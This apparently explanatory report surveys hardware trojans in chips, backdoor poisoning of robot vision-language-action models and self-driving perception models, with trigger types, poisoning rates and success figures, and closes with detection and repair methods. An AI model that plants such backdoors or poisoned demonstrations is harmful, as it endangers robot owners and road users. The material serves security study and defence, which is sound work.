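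Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which one team member altered the chips' design files, because trojans could not be added to existing chips. The others then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what or where they were. Each chip had ten differences, four extra cells and six replaced ones.

| Chip generation | Cells on the chip | Extra cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
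|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 alterations. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the one with the smallest features. The 517 false alarms are few for 3.4 million cells, and an engineer can rule out many of them by looking at the picture. Dust caused some of them, and a single speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

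These results are encouraging for a robot's microcontrollers, many of which come from similar chip generations. They are less encouraging for the primary computer, whose AI processor is likely to be much newer and larger. The team photographed slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At the same speed, photographing a chip of 100 square millimetres would take about five months.

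In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues later analysed the same images by comparing the positions of each cell's vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner's team had missed. It also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip, where bright flaws in the images looked like vias.

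Puschner's team replaced cells at random, but a real attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. In all four chips, Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but look almost the same in the pictures. Most of these pairs are inversions, in which one cell outputs a 1 wherever the other outputs a 0. On the 28 nm chip, the cells in five pairs matched so exactly that their method could not tell them apart.

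To see what an attacker could do with such a pair, the team swapped two cells in the 28 nm version of a small processor's design. The processor then treated every program as having full privileges. The team did not manufacture the modified chip. Because this trojan has no trigger, a functional test could expose it by attempting a forbidden operation. They expect that adding a trigger would take many more swaps.

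As a remedy, the team barred the nine cell types in those five pairs from the 28 nm design, which increased its area and power use and reduced its speed by less than 0.05% each. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Only the chip's designer can bar cells, and only before manufacture.

Imaging also needs a trustworthy reference, and both teams assumed that the design was clean. If a trojan arrived in a licensed block of circuitry, the chip will match its design and the comparison will miss it. Ordinary images also miss dopant trojans, which show up only in slower, more laborious imaging.

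### What a sample can show

This kind of imaging destroys the chip. X-ray methods can leave it intact, but those with enough resolution have so far needed a particle accelerator, and infrared imaging gives less detail. In practice, a laboratory takes apart a random sample and assumes that the rest of the batch is the same.

If 1% of a large batch is altered, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips include no altered one is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If only 0.1% is altered, the chance rises to 74%. Both figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, a batch with 1% altered chips will pass 22% of the time. At 36 hours per chip, imaging all 300 would take one microscope 450 days of continuous use.

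Taking apart a sample of chips works best for detecting changes a foundry made to its masks. It can't detect changes a repairer made to a single robot. Nobody has taken apart the chip in a working robot, so clean results from other chips make tampering less likely but don't rule it out.

### Who can run each test

The main obstacle to detection is often lack of access to the design. Sisejkovic and colleagues trace which files each company holds. The chip's designer has the original description, an outside design house may receive that description or the netlist, and the foundry gets the finished layout. A robot maker that buys a standard microcontroller normally gets a datasheet instead of these files.

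| Test | Chip designer | Robot maker | Buyer of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design checks | Yes, though a licensed block may be hard to examine | Only for chips it designs itself | No |
| Functional testing | Yes, including internal signals | Against the datasheet | Only by watching how the robot behaves |
| Side-channel measurement | Yes, with a simulated reference | By comparing units, or with a reference from the supplier | By hiring a laboratory to compare several robots |
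| Imaging | Yes, with a specialist laboratory | Only if the supplier shares the layout | Hardly ever |

A robot maker can ask a chip supplier for the layout, or ask it to have an independent laboratory do the comparison, though a small customer has little power to insist. Without the layout, the robot maker can still record measurements from each delivery and investigate any sudden change. This may reveal a substituted part even if nobody can identify what is wrong with it.

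For a buyer, sensors are easier to check than processors, because a sensor's reading should agree with something in the outside world. For example, the buyer can tilt a robot by a known angle and see whether the reported angle is right. This finds a sensor that already gives false readings, but not one that will give them only after a trigger. A bill of materials would list the chips in the robot but not show what is inside them. Someone who owns twenty identical robots can at least compare them and send any that differs to a laboratory.

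## How can poisoned demonstrations plant a hidden behaviour in a robot?

An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a robot's model by tampering with the recordings the model learns from, without touching the robot. Comparing twenty identical robots may expose one with an altered chip, but it won't reveal this behaviour, because all twenty run the same model.

Several teams have used poisoned demonstrations to plant hidden behaviours in real robot arms. A few poisoned recordings among hundreds can be enough to make an arm fail whenever a trigger is present. Getting the arm to carry out a whole task of the attacker's choosing is much harder. Researchers who did this reliably with only about 1% of the data poisoned also assumed that the attacker ran the training.

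### How a few recordings change what a robot does

A vision-language-action model (VLA) learns mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. Each recording contains the written instruction and, many times a second, the camera images, the position of each joint and the movement that the person steering the arm commanded. As Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, explain, training then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. The quantity it minimises is

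−log p(movement | images, instruction, joint positions)

averaged over every recorded moment. Nothing in that formula checks whether the movement was sensible or had anything to do with the instruction.

Suppose a developer has 45 recordings of someone putting a can of soup in a basket. An attacker adds five more in which a box with a warning label is also on the table, and the person picks up the box and puts it to one side. The written instruction is still to put the soup in the basket. The model can fit all 50 recordings by learning to reach for the soup when no box is in view and for the box when it is. A developer who tests the robot without the box will see nothing wrong.

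The poisoning rate is the share of all training examples that are poisoned. Five poisoned examples in a total of 50 give a rate of 10%, and two added to 200 clean ones give 2/202, or about 1%. Researchers normally calculate the rate over the fine-tuning data alone, excluding the far larger set of data used to train the base model.

A trigger can be an object, but *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey from April 2026, also lists words in the instruction, patterns of pixels and the robot's own state, and classes attacks that use any of these as training-time attacks. Somebody has to produce the trigger to set off the behaviour, by leaving the object on the table, wording the instruction a certain way or setting the arm's pose. As with a hardware trojan, the trigger also has to be rare, because if a kitchen robot misbehaved at the sight of any white mug, its owner would notice within days.

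The payload can be a failed task, a single action or whole task chosen by the attacker, or a gradual drift. VLAs often predict a short run of movements and carry it out before taking a new observation. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues) exploits this by letting small errors add up until the arm is off course.

How much an attacker can achieve depends on what they control. Someone who contributes recordings cannot see the model or decide how the developer trains it. A firm that trains the model for a customer controls the whole process. Someone who publishes a base model has the same control until a developer downloads and fine-tunes it.

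### An attacker who only contributes data

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes GoBA, an attack that trains a robot to change its behaviour when it sees a particular object, here a box. The researchers tested it in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks. They added poisoned demonstrations to the training data at a rate of 10%, and the attacker had no access to the model. With the box in view, the vision-language-action (VLA) model π0 picked it up and put it in the attacker's chosen place in 97.0% of trials. Another VLA, OpenVLA, did so in 58.4%, and in most of its remaining trials it went for the box but fumbled it or put it down in the wrong place. Without the box, both models did their ordinary tasks about as well as before.

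Ten per cent is a high poisoning rate. To reach it, an attacker would have to add about 55 poisoned demonstrations to a developer's 500 clean ones.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, needed far less poisoned data because their attack triggers only one action, opening the gripper, which makes the arm drop whatever it is holding. They poisoned 0.31% of the demonstrations, which works out at one or two of the 432 in their dataset. In 98.67% to 99.83% of simulated trials, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second of the trigger appearing.

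The trigger in those trials was a red circle drawn into the corner of the camera image. An attacker would need either access to the camera feed or a real object that appears in the same part of the image. When Xu and colleagues moved the circle to places it had not occupied in training, the success rate fell sharply. They also tried the attack on a real robot arm, with a small blue cube as the trigger, and called its efficacy "non-trivial".

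*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier version of the gripper attack on a real Franka arm and found a lower success rate. With 4% of the data poisoned, the attack left the arm static, which counted as success, in only 20% of trials. The *AttackVLA* team shares several members with Xu's.

Li and colleagues' own attack, BackdoorVLA, is meant to make the robot carry out a whole task chosen by the attacker. It uses two triggers together, an object in view and an odd phrase in the instruction. On the Franka arm, the object was a blue cube. The team trained one model to put a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin when both triggers were present, and another to put the chicken on a plate. At the same 4% rate, the arm carried out the attacker's task in 50% of trials on average, and it completed ordinary tasks without the triggers 60% of the time. An arm that fails 40% of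 ordinary tasks will also fail some of the attacker's even when the backdoor is activated, so the triggers may activate it in more than 50% of trials.

A contributor seems able to carry out this attack, since it needs only ordinary training on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, but they cannot control how long the developer trains the model. Li and colleagues found that the attack weakened when training went on too long, and they chose a training length for each model that balanced the attack's performance against the cost of training.

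The two teams' results also conflict on whether words or images work better as triggers. Xu and colleagues found that text triggers worked erratically at the very low poisoning rate they used, and that adding text to a visual trigger did not consistently improve it. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the phrase alone succeeded in 67% of trials, the object alone in 46% and the two together in 58%. The experiments used different poisoning rates and payloads, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

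### Three bad recordings on a cheap arm

The clearest example with very little data uses a text trigger on the SO-101, a low-cost arm. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) recorded 320 training demonstrations of the arm placing a Lego brick on a black square. They then added one or three poisoned demonstrations, in which the instruction contained a made-up word and the arm moved to one fixed pose. They tested each model in 90 trials with the word and 30 without it.

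| Poisoned demonstrations added | Task success without the word | Task success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned demonstrations, the arm moved to the fixed pose whenever the trigger word appeared, even in a part of the sentence where the word had never appeared during training. With only one poisoned demonstration, the arm still moved roughly towards the brick but seldom completed the task.

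A nonsense word cut the unpoisoned model's success rate almost in half, to 27.8%, presumably because the model had never seen such an instruction. That 27.8% is the fair baseline for the poisoned model's 0%. Comparing the 0% with the poisoned model's own 50% would attribute to the poison some damage that the word did by itself.

Bühler and Schutera tested one task, one model and one trigger word. Their poisoned recordings came from the same bench and the same robot as the clean ones. An outsider who contributes data can rarely match the victim's set-up so closely.

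### A starting pose as the trigger

Objects look different under different lighting and from different angles, which makes them unreliable triggers outside a simulator. Guo and colleagues instead used the robot arm's starting pose, because joint sensor readings don't change with the lighting. They searched for a pose close to the normal one but distinct enough for a model to learn. They used a stand-in model for the search, so an attacker would not need the victim's model.

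They poisoned 10% of the data and tested five models on five tasks with a real SO-101 arm, including opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Depending on the model and the task, the arm failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials that began in the trigger pose. Any failure counted as a success for the attacker, and the poisoned models also failed in 3% to 21% of trials that began in a normal pose. The main comparison gives no failure rate for an unpoisoned model starting in the trigger pose. This is a real gap given Bühler and Schutera's result with the nonsense word, although a pose so close to normal should cause fewer failures by itself.

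The attack's success depended heavily on which bad movements the model was trained to make. When Guo and colleagues paired the trigger with random movements, the attack on one model succeeded in about 68% to 76% of trials, and the model's ordinary performance fell sharply. When they reversed every movement in the original demonstration instead, the attack succeeded in about 90% of trials and the model kept most of its skill. Reversed movements follow a consistent rule, so a model can learn them from fewer examples than random ones.

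After poisoning the data, an attacker still needs someone to put the arm in the chosen pose. Guo and colleagues suggest a maintenance technician, who has good reason to reset joints. A technician with this access could often do damage more directly, but a slightly unusual starting pose would leave much less evidence than, say, a cut cable.

### An attacker who runs the training

Training a large model is expensive, and some developers pay another firm to do it. *BadVLA* (2025) assumes that this firm is the attacker and can therefore change the training procedure as well as the data.

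The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images so that ordinary images produce nearly the same internal signals as in an untampered copy, while images containing the trigger produce very different ones. The attacker then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data only. The part that chooses movements never learns to handle the altered signals, so it produces incoherent motion when the trigger appears.

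In simulation, the arm almost always failed when the trigger was present. *BadVLA* reports average attack success rates of 96% to 98% for three different triggers, using a score that also penalises any loss of ordinary skill. In one test, the model's task success rate without the trigger fell from 96.7% to 95.0%, and with the trigger it fell to zero, giving a score of 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. The score does not measure where the arm goes, which the attacker cannot control. When Guo and colleagues ran the same attack on their real arm, the failure rate was between 54% and 76%.

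*BadVLA* also tested plain data poisoning, and the resulting model failed every task, with or without the trigger. However, the poisoned examples in that test carried random movements, whereas the data-only attacks that worked all gave the model something consistent to imitate. The result is therefore not strong evidence against an attacker who can only alter the training data.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the most effective attack at a low poisoning rate in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. Their attacker can inspect the model and controls how it trains. The researchers start by observing that clean and poisoned examples pull the model's weights in different directions. If 99 examples in 100 are clean, the clean ones mostly determine how the weights change. Under ordinary training, they found that the two kinds of example pulled in opposing directions in 68% of cases. *ATAAT*,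 by Chen, Long and colleagues, identifies the same conflict as a core reason older attack methods fail on VLAs.

Huang and colleagues get around it in two ways. They first use a computer to adjust the trigger object's surface pattern, size and position until the model responds strongly to the object. They then train separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned examples, and merge both sets into the model at the end so no separate add-on remains for anyone to find.

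Their simulations also show what happens to GoBA when the attacker has only 1% of the data. In every trial below, the trigger was present and the attacker wanted the arm to move a particular object to a particular place:

| Model | Unpoisoned: own task failed | GoBA: own task failed | GoBA: attacker's task done | Huang and colleagues: own task failed | Huang and colleagues: attacker's task done |
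|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32% | 94% | 8% | 99% | 75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6% | 80% | 17% | 95% | 79% |
| π0 | 9% | 73% | 13% | 91% | 78% |
| π0.5 | 6% | 74% | 14% | 89% | 80% |

BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in 11% to 18% of trials, about as often as GoBA. So an attacker who poisons 1% of the data and relies on ordinary mixed training can usually stop the robot from doing its job, but can seldom make it complete a different task.

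The robots in the GoBA and BackdoorVLA trials nearly always moved towards the trigger object. Failures came later, while they were grasping, carrying or releasing it. An arm that gets through each stage 80% of the time will complete a five-stage task only 33% of the time. This also helps explain why Xu and colleagues could open a gripper so reliably with even less poisoned data, because their payload had a single stage.

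GoBA's 13% on π0 is far below the 97% that Zhou and colleagues reported with ten times the poisoning rate. Part of the drop may come from Huang and colleagues' stricter test, which required the object to rest stably on a plate or in another specified place. The original payload was to put a box down on one side of the table.

### What happened on the real arm

Huang and colleagues then trained one π0.5 model for a real six-jointed arm. It learned four tasks, each from 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations, making eight poisoned demonstrations in total. The trigger was an extra blue cup, and the hidden behaviour was to put that cup on a white plate.

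With the blue cup present, the arm put the cup on the plate in 46 of 80 trials and failed its own task in 72. Without the cup, it completed its own task in 48 of 80 trials, almost as often as an unpoisoned model (50 of 80).

The 72 failures overstate the attack's effect, because this arm failed 32 times in 80 with no trigger. The extra cup on the table may also have distracted it, and the team reports no real-arm trials of an unpoisoned model with the cup in view. The 46 completed tasks are much better evidence, because an arm that was merely malfunctioning would not pick up a particular cup and set it down on a particular plate. With only 80 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%. The rate also varied by task, from 8 in 20 to 14 in 20.

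The attacker here also ran the training, so this result doesn't prove that two bad recordings in a public dataset can hijack a robot. But one of the team's simulated comparisons suggests that someone who only contributed recordings could succeed more often than the GoBA figures imply. With Huang and colleagues' full training method and an ordinary trigger object, the robot completed the attacker's task in 20.4% of trials. With the computer-adjusted trigger and a single shared set of added weights, which is closer to normal training, it did so in 68.8%. With both the adjusted trigger and the full method, it did so in 86.4%.

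Most of the improvement therefore came from adjusting the trigger, which requires a copy of a model but not control of the developer's training. An attacker could adjust the trigger using a public base model and then contribute recordings that show the resulting object. The team did not test this attack, and the object might well lose its effect on a model that the developer had trained differently.

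### An attacker who publishes a base model

A developer who downloads a base model inherits whatever its publisher trained into it, so one upload could affect many developers. Gong and colleagues describe how a backdoor in a published checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can affect a robot's other components and make the robot move unsafely.

The publisher has as much freedom during training as *BadVLA*'s attacker but knows less about the victim. The publisher does not know which arm the developer will use, where its cameras will be or what tasks it will learn. A backdoor that makes the robot fail would probably work more reliably across these differences than one that makes it put a certain cup on a certain plate.

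The developer's fine-tuning may also weaken the backdoor, though some backdoors have largely survived it in simulation. Xu and colleagues mention an attack designed for this route, called INFUSE, which hides the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes.

Evidence from real robot arms is most limited for an attacker who publishes a backdoored base model. Bühler and Schutera, Guo et al., Li et al. and Huang et al. all planted their backdoors during the last round of training and tested the resulting model. The backdoor in a published base model would have to survive a further round of training, which the attacker does not control.

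### Open robot datasets

Developers can get other people's demonstrations from LeRobot, an open-source robotics library and platform. Bühler and Schutera cite a count of 481 community datasets on it, with 22,900 recordings in total. Contributors record the data in laboratories, homes and elsewhere, with widely varying equipment and care, and Bühler and Schutera warn that nothing guarantees the data's integrity. Developers also train base models on community data, so a contributor's bad recordings could affect a model that other people download.

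To poison 1% of the whole collection, an attacker would have to contribute about 230 recordings. Bühler and Schutera point out that the attacker would not need a robot, because their method reuses existing images and changes only the instruction and the recorded movements. It is unknown whether 230 recordings would be enough, or far more than enough. Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples worked on models of very different sizes. If robot models behave the same way, the number of poisoned recordings needed would not grow in proportion to the dataset. But a large robot collection covers many machines and tasks, and a few recordings of a Lego brick on one bench may have no effect on a different arm in a different room.

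An attacker can, however, poison a single dataset rather than the whole collection. A developer who wants a robot to do one job may fine-tune on just one dataset, and the LeRobot datasets in that count contain an average of 48 recordings each. Poisoning five of 48 recordings gives a rate of just over 10%, about the rate that Zhou and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used. An attacker who uploads the dataset doesn't need anyone else to accept the poisoned recordings into it.

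Some poisoned recordings would be easier to spot than others. Bühler and Schutera's recordings each repeat one still image throughout, which anyone who played the video would notice. Zhou and colleagues' recordings show a person competently picking up a box and putting it down, but the accompanying instruction mentions soup. Contributors also mislabel recordings by accident, so a reviewer who found five of these would have trouble telling sabotage from carelessness.

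A planted behaviour could also have a legitimate purpose. Guo and colleagues propose that dataset owners use the starting-pose method as a watermark. An owner who suspected a company of training on their data without permission could put its robot in the secret pose and see whether it made the planted movement. In their tests, the method picked out the right pose from a set of candidates 97% of the time. A developer who discovered such a response in a robot could not tell from the response alone whether a dataset owner or an attacker had planted it.

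## Can a self-driving system be poisoned in the same way?

Yes, researchers have done this in the laboratory, poisoning the models that recognize road signs, find lanes, detect pedestrians and plan a car's path. They have not shown that an outsider could get poisoned data into a carmaker's training set, or that a complete car in traffic would then do what the attacker wanted.

### From road signs to whole scenes

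The idea goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the experiment with the yellow square on a stop sign. *BadNets* tested three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: the square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Depending on the trigger, the model classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs, and its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell by no more than three points. The team also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

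Their attacker ran the training, but they also tested a case in which someone downloads the poisoned model and retrains part of it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9% of unmarked Swedish signs correctly and 61.6% of marked ones. The same marks lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by only 2.5 points, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. Swapping a file in a public model collection also looked easy at the time. In one popular collection, the team found 22 listings with no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm a file is unaltered.

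A sign classifier only labels part of a picture. Later researchers attacked models that output lane lines or planned paths, where an error steers the car more directly. They also looked for triggers that fit the scene. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, combines graffiti with cross-lingual text to attack driving models that take written instructions. Some attacks no longer need wrong labels, so checking every label will not reveal them.

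### BadDreamer: the rider who disappears

Some newer driving systems contain a world model, which predicts the next camera images from the last few. A second model, the action module, uses that prediction to plan the car's path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned only the world model.

The researchers used eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The world model receives the first four frames and learns to predict the last four. In the poisoned clips, the researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged. The rider wasn't in the original footage, so the last four frames show the road without one. From enough of these clips, the model learns to predict that delivery riders in yellow will disappear.

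The team then froze the world model and trained the action module on clean driving data. When the rider appeared in a test clip, the world model usually predicted a clear road and the action module planned to keep going.

| Share of training clips poisoned | Rider missing from the prediction | Car plans to keep going when it should slow or stop | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
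| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

These figures are for clips that show the rider in all four opening frames. When the rider appears in only some of those frames, the last figure in the table falls from 86.2% to 64.8%. The unpoisoned system also failed on one rider in eight, so the poison accounts for about 74 of the 86 percentage points.

Similar-looking road users also set off the backdoor. A rider in blue produced the full failure in 24.6% of clips and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Both rates are far below the 86.2% for the intended rider, and Shuai and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the backdoor responds mainly to that rider. But these rates of accidental activation are high for a backdoor that has to stay hidden. A car on any test drive through a city will encounter dozens of cyclists, and testers would notice if it failed to yield to a quarter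 of them. Some of the failures may have nothing to do with the poison, though, and the paper gives no rates for an unpoisoned system tested with the same two controls.

The trigger is also common in many cities, so the attacker doesn't have to stage it. But the attacker then can't choose when the car fails, and the developer is likely to notice the pattern. A rarer costume might avoid both problems.

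All the clips were recordings, so the planned path never moved a car or changed what the camera recorded next. A real car that planned badly in one instant might still brake half a second later, as the rider came closer. The team did not measure collisions, and tested one system with one front camera. It is also unclear how many clips the percentages are based on. The appendix lists 28 validation windows for the 5% model, but 92.5% of 28 is not a whole number, so the team presumably used other clips or repeated runs.

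### A trigger made of traffic

The trigger can be the way nearby cars move, so an attacker doesn't have to place an object or have someone wear particular clothes. In the simplest attack in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the victim car swerves left when two cars overtake it at the same moment.

The attack targeted driving agents in MetaDrive, a simulator. The agents learned from a fixed set of recorded drives in which every action carries a reward. The attacker added drives containing the trigger, with the agent's action and reward changed, at a poisoning rate of 10%. When the trigger was two cars overtaking together, the poisoned agent failed to reach its destination in every run, on easy, medium and hard roads. When the trigger was a more complicated pattern, in which one car brakes while another overtakes,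 the agent failed in 90% of runs on easy roads and 56% on hard ones. These figures include failures from any cause, and an unpoisoned agent failed in 18% of runs on the hard roads.

At first, agents trained on the poisoned drives alone failed in 78% to 100% of runs with traffic that merely resembled the trigger, such as one car overtaking. To reduce these false activations, Chen and colleagues added an equal number of "patch" drives, which show correct responses to near-matches of the trigger. The failure rate in similar traffic fell to between 0% and 13%. On medium and hard roads, that is below the unpoisoned agent's ordinary failure rate, so the patch drives seem to have removed nearly all the false activations.

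They also roughly double the amount of data the attacker has to supply, to nearly a fifth of the total. According to *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), even a 10% rate limits the practicality and stealth of an earlier attack on this kind of agent.

MetaDrive gives its agents clean descriptions of their surroundings, so they don't have to locate two overtaking cars from raw sensor data. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker is a labelling firm that can rewrite the victim's recorded steering. This seems doubtful, because steering records come from the car, and a developer who kept the original log could find the change by comparing the two files.

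### Lanes, lidar and a few real vehicles

The tests closest to a real road concern lane detection. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used two traffic cones as the trigger, one upright and one lying down, at a set position beside the lane. They added the cones to between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training images (under 3%) and redrew the lane lines in those images. On test images with the cones, four poisoned lane detectors gave headings that were off by 18 to 26 degrees on average, compared with about 3 degrees at most for unpoisoned detectors. The errors were nearly as large with 20 poisoned images as with 100.

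Han and colleagues also tried the attack on a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The ground vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn and drove into roadside trees. Han and colleagues present these tests in pictures and videos and don't report the number of runs, so the tests show that the attack can work on a moving vehicle but not how often it does.

*Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) reports 180 test cases, but the vehicle was a Jetbot, a small robot, travelling at 1 km/h. A simple program steered it using the detected lane lines.

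Results on datasets may not carry over to the road. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), Liao, Cao and colleagues, some of them at the carmaker Changan, poisoned 10% of a lane detector's training images to make it report lanes to one side of their true position. The attack succeeded 74% of the time on a standard dataset and 57% of the time on 100 photographs taken on closed roads, with real cones as the trigger. Simulated rain, blur or obstruction lowered this to between 45% and 49%. The first two figures are not quite comparable, because the trigger in the dataset test was a patch of mud. The team did not drive a car with the poisoned detector.

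For lidar, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, chose a trigger that a real sensor would pick up, a highly reflective coating on a vehicle. A poisoned detector shrinks the box it draws around that vehicle or misses the vehicle. They report a 93.5% success rate, using lidar and camera data they recorded outdoors. Their attacker changes the labels as well as the lidar data.

In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) poisoned a detector's training data without changing the labels. They added a cluster of points to one car in each of 16 of the 3,260 training frames (0.5%), so that the detector would learn to associate the cluster with cars. When they put the cluster on pedestrians and cyclists, the detector reported 73% of them as cars and missed nearly all the rest.

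Several details weaken this result. When Parsons and Li repeated the whole experiment with a random cluster, the detector reported 42% as cars and missed the other 58%, so the careful design of the cluster affected how the detector failed more than whether it failed. The cluster started as a ball two metres across, which would be hard to overlook on a pedestrian. The researchers counted even a low-confidence car within three metres as a success. The poisoning lowered the detector's accuracy on clean data by 6.1 points, which a developer might well notice. On a second detector, with 10% of the data poisoned, the random cluster produced more false cars than the designed one. Parsons and Li used only simulated points and leave open whether a physical object would have the same effect.

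None of these teams tested a poisoned model inside the full software of a production car, with its other sensors, maps and emergency braking. The published experiments cannot show whether such a car would follow or ignore a lane that bends 25 degrees away from its map, because nearly all of them measure only the output of one model.

### Where an outsider could reach the data

Public driving datasets are the easiest for an outsider to tamper with, and a carmaker's own fleet recordings are the hardest. Companies with large fleets need public data the least, so tampering with it is less likely to affect them.

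**Fleet logs.** When a company records with its own cars and labels the results itself, Parsons and Li see no natural way for an outsider to change the labels, but an outsider can still change what the cars record. Parsons and Li suggest that an attacker could put a physical object on a few cars that data-collection vehicles will record, although their experiment only simulated this. In *Bait and Switch* (2020), the attacker alters billboards near traffic lights so that the company's cars record the trigger. In a simulated city with 37 traffic lights, a model's accuracy at reading the lights fell from over 99% to 84% when the attacker had altered billboards near three of them, and to 35% when the attacker had done so for all 37. The attacker has to know where the fleet drives and hope that the company trains on those recordings. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*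 (2026) also lists intercepting data during collection as a route for poisoning.

The size of a fleet's dataset also makes it harder to poison, at least if an attack needs a fixed share of the frames. At half a per cent, an attacker would have to poison 16 frames in a dataset of 3,260, but 50,000 in a dataset of ten million. None of these driving studies tested whether a small, fixed number of frames would be enough in a dataset that large, as it may be for language models.

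**Labelling firms** are probably the best route into a carmaker's private data, because the carmaker hands it over to them. Outside labelling is normal. Chen and colleagues note that the datasets nuScenes and PandaSet credit the firm Scale AI, and that a third, BDD100K, used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A labeller can move a lane line in the labels but usually can't alter the developer's copy of the image, so the trigger must already be in the picture. A labeller could use Han and colleagues' cones as the trigger if an accomplice put them out where the fleet drives. *BadDreamer* would instead need someone who can edit the recordings, such as a company that sells driving data.

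**Public datasets.** Anyone can upload a robot demonstration to a community platform, but the best-known driving datasets each come from a single organisation. An attacker would have to break in and alter the original, or persuade people to download an altered copy, which a developer could detect by comparing checksums. Developers who build on other people's work are the most exposed. Shuai and colleagues point out that developers often adapt driving world models from outside logs and published checkpoints, and the system they attacked had already been trained on three outside datasets before the attack.

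**Synthetic scenes.** Developers can also train driving models on artificial scenes, including those generated by world models. A poisoned world model could produce thousands of scenes in which yellow riders vanish. A driving model trained on those scenes might learn to ignore such riders, even if nobody had edited the recordings in its training data. None of the studies above tried this.

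## Can a poisoned model be found or repaired?

A developer can sometimes detect a poisoned model, but nobody has a dependable way to show that a model is clean. The developer can screen the training data, scan the finished model, retrain it on clean data, or monitor it while it controls the robot. Monitoring has produced the best results on real robot arms so far, mostly against triggers that a camera can see.

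### Screening the training data

Screening removes bad recordings before training, so it is the only one of these defences that can stop a backdoor from forming. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mentions methods that look for examples that have unusual features, form their own cluster, or pull the model's weights in an unusual direction. The last approach might suit robot data, since Huang and colleagues found that clean and poisoned demonstrations often pull the weights in opposing directions.

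A screening tool has to find nearly every poisoned example, though. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment with the Lego brick, a single poisoned demonstration among 321 spoiled most trials that contained the trigger word, so a tool that found two of three poisoned recordings would have left much of the damage in place. An attacker can also poison a dataset without making any single example look suspicious, as *Poison Frogs!*, an early study of image classifiers, showed.

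Someone who downloads a base model without its training data cannot screen that data for poison. For this reason TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, left data screening mostly out of its scope. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), also calls it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and outside models it relies on.

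### Scanning a finished model

TrojAI began in 2020 and focused on models that had already finished training. Its evaluators, including the standards agency NIST, gave competing teams' software a mixture of clean and backdoored models to tell apart. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, agents that learn by trial and error, malware detection and, from 2024, large language models.

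The teams settled on two main methods. One, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the model's stored numbers without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of similar models. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A robot developer would also face a version of the golden-chip problem, because there may be no comparable VLA known to be clean.

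The other method, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Neural Cleanse, an early example, takes each label a classifier can give and searches for a small patch that makes the model give that label to any picture. A classifier that distinguishes 43 kinds of road sign needs 43 searches. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the model is suspect. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, but it takes far more computing than weight analysis.

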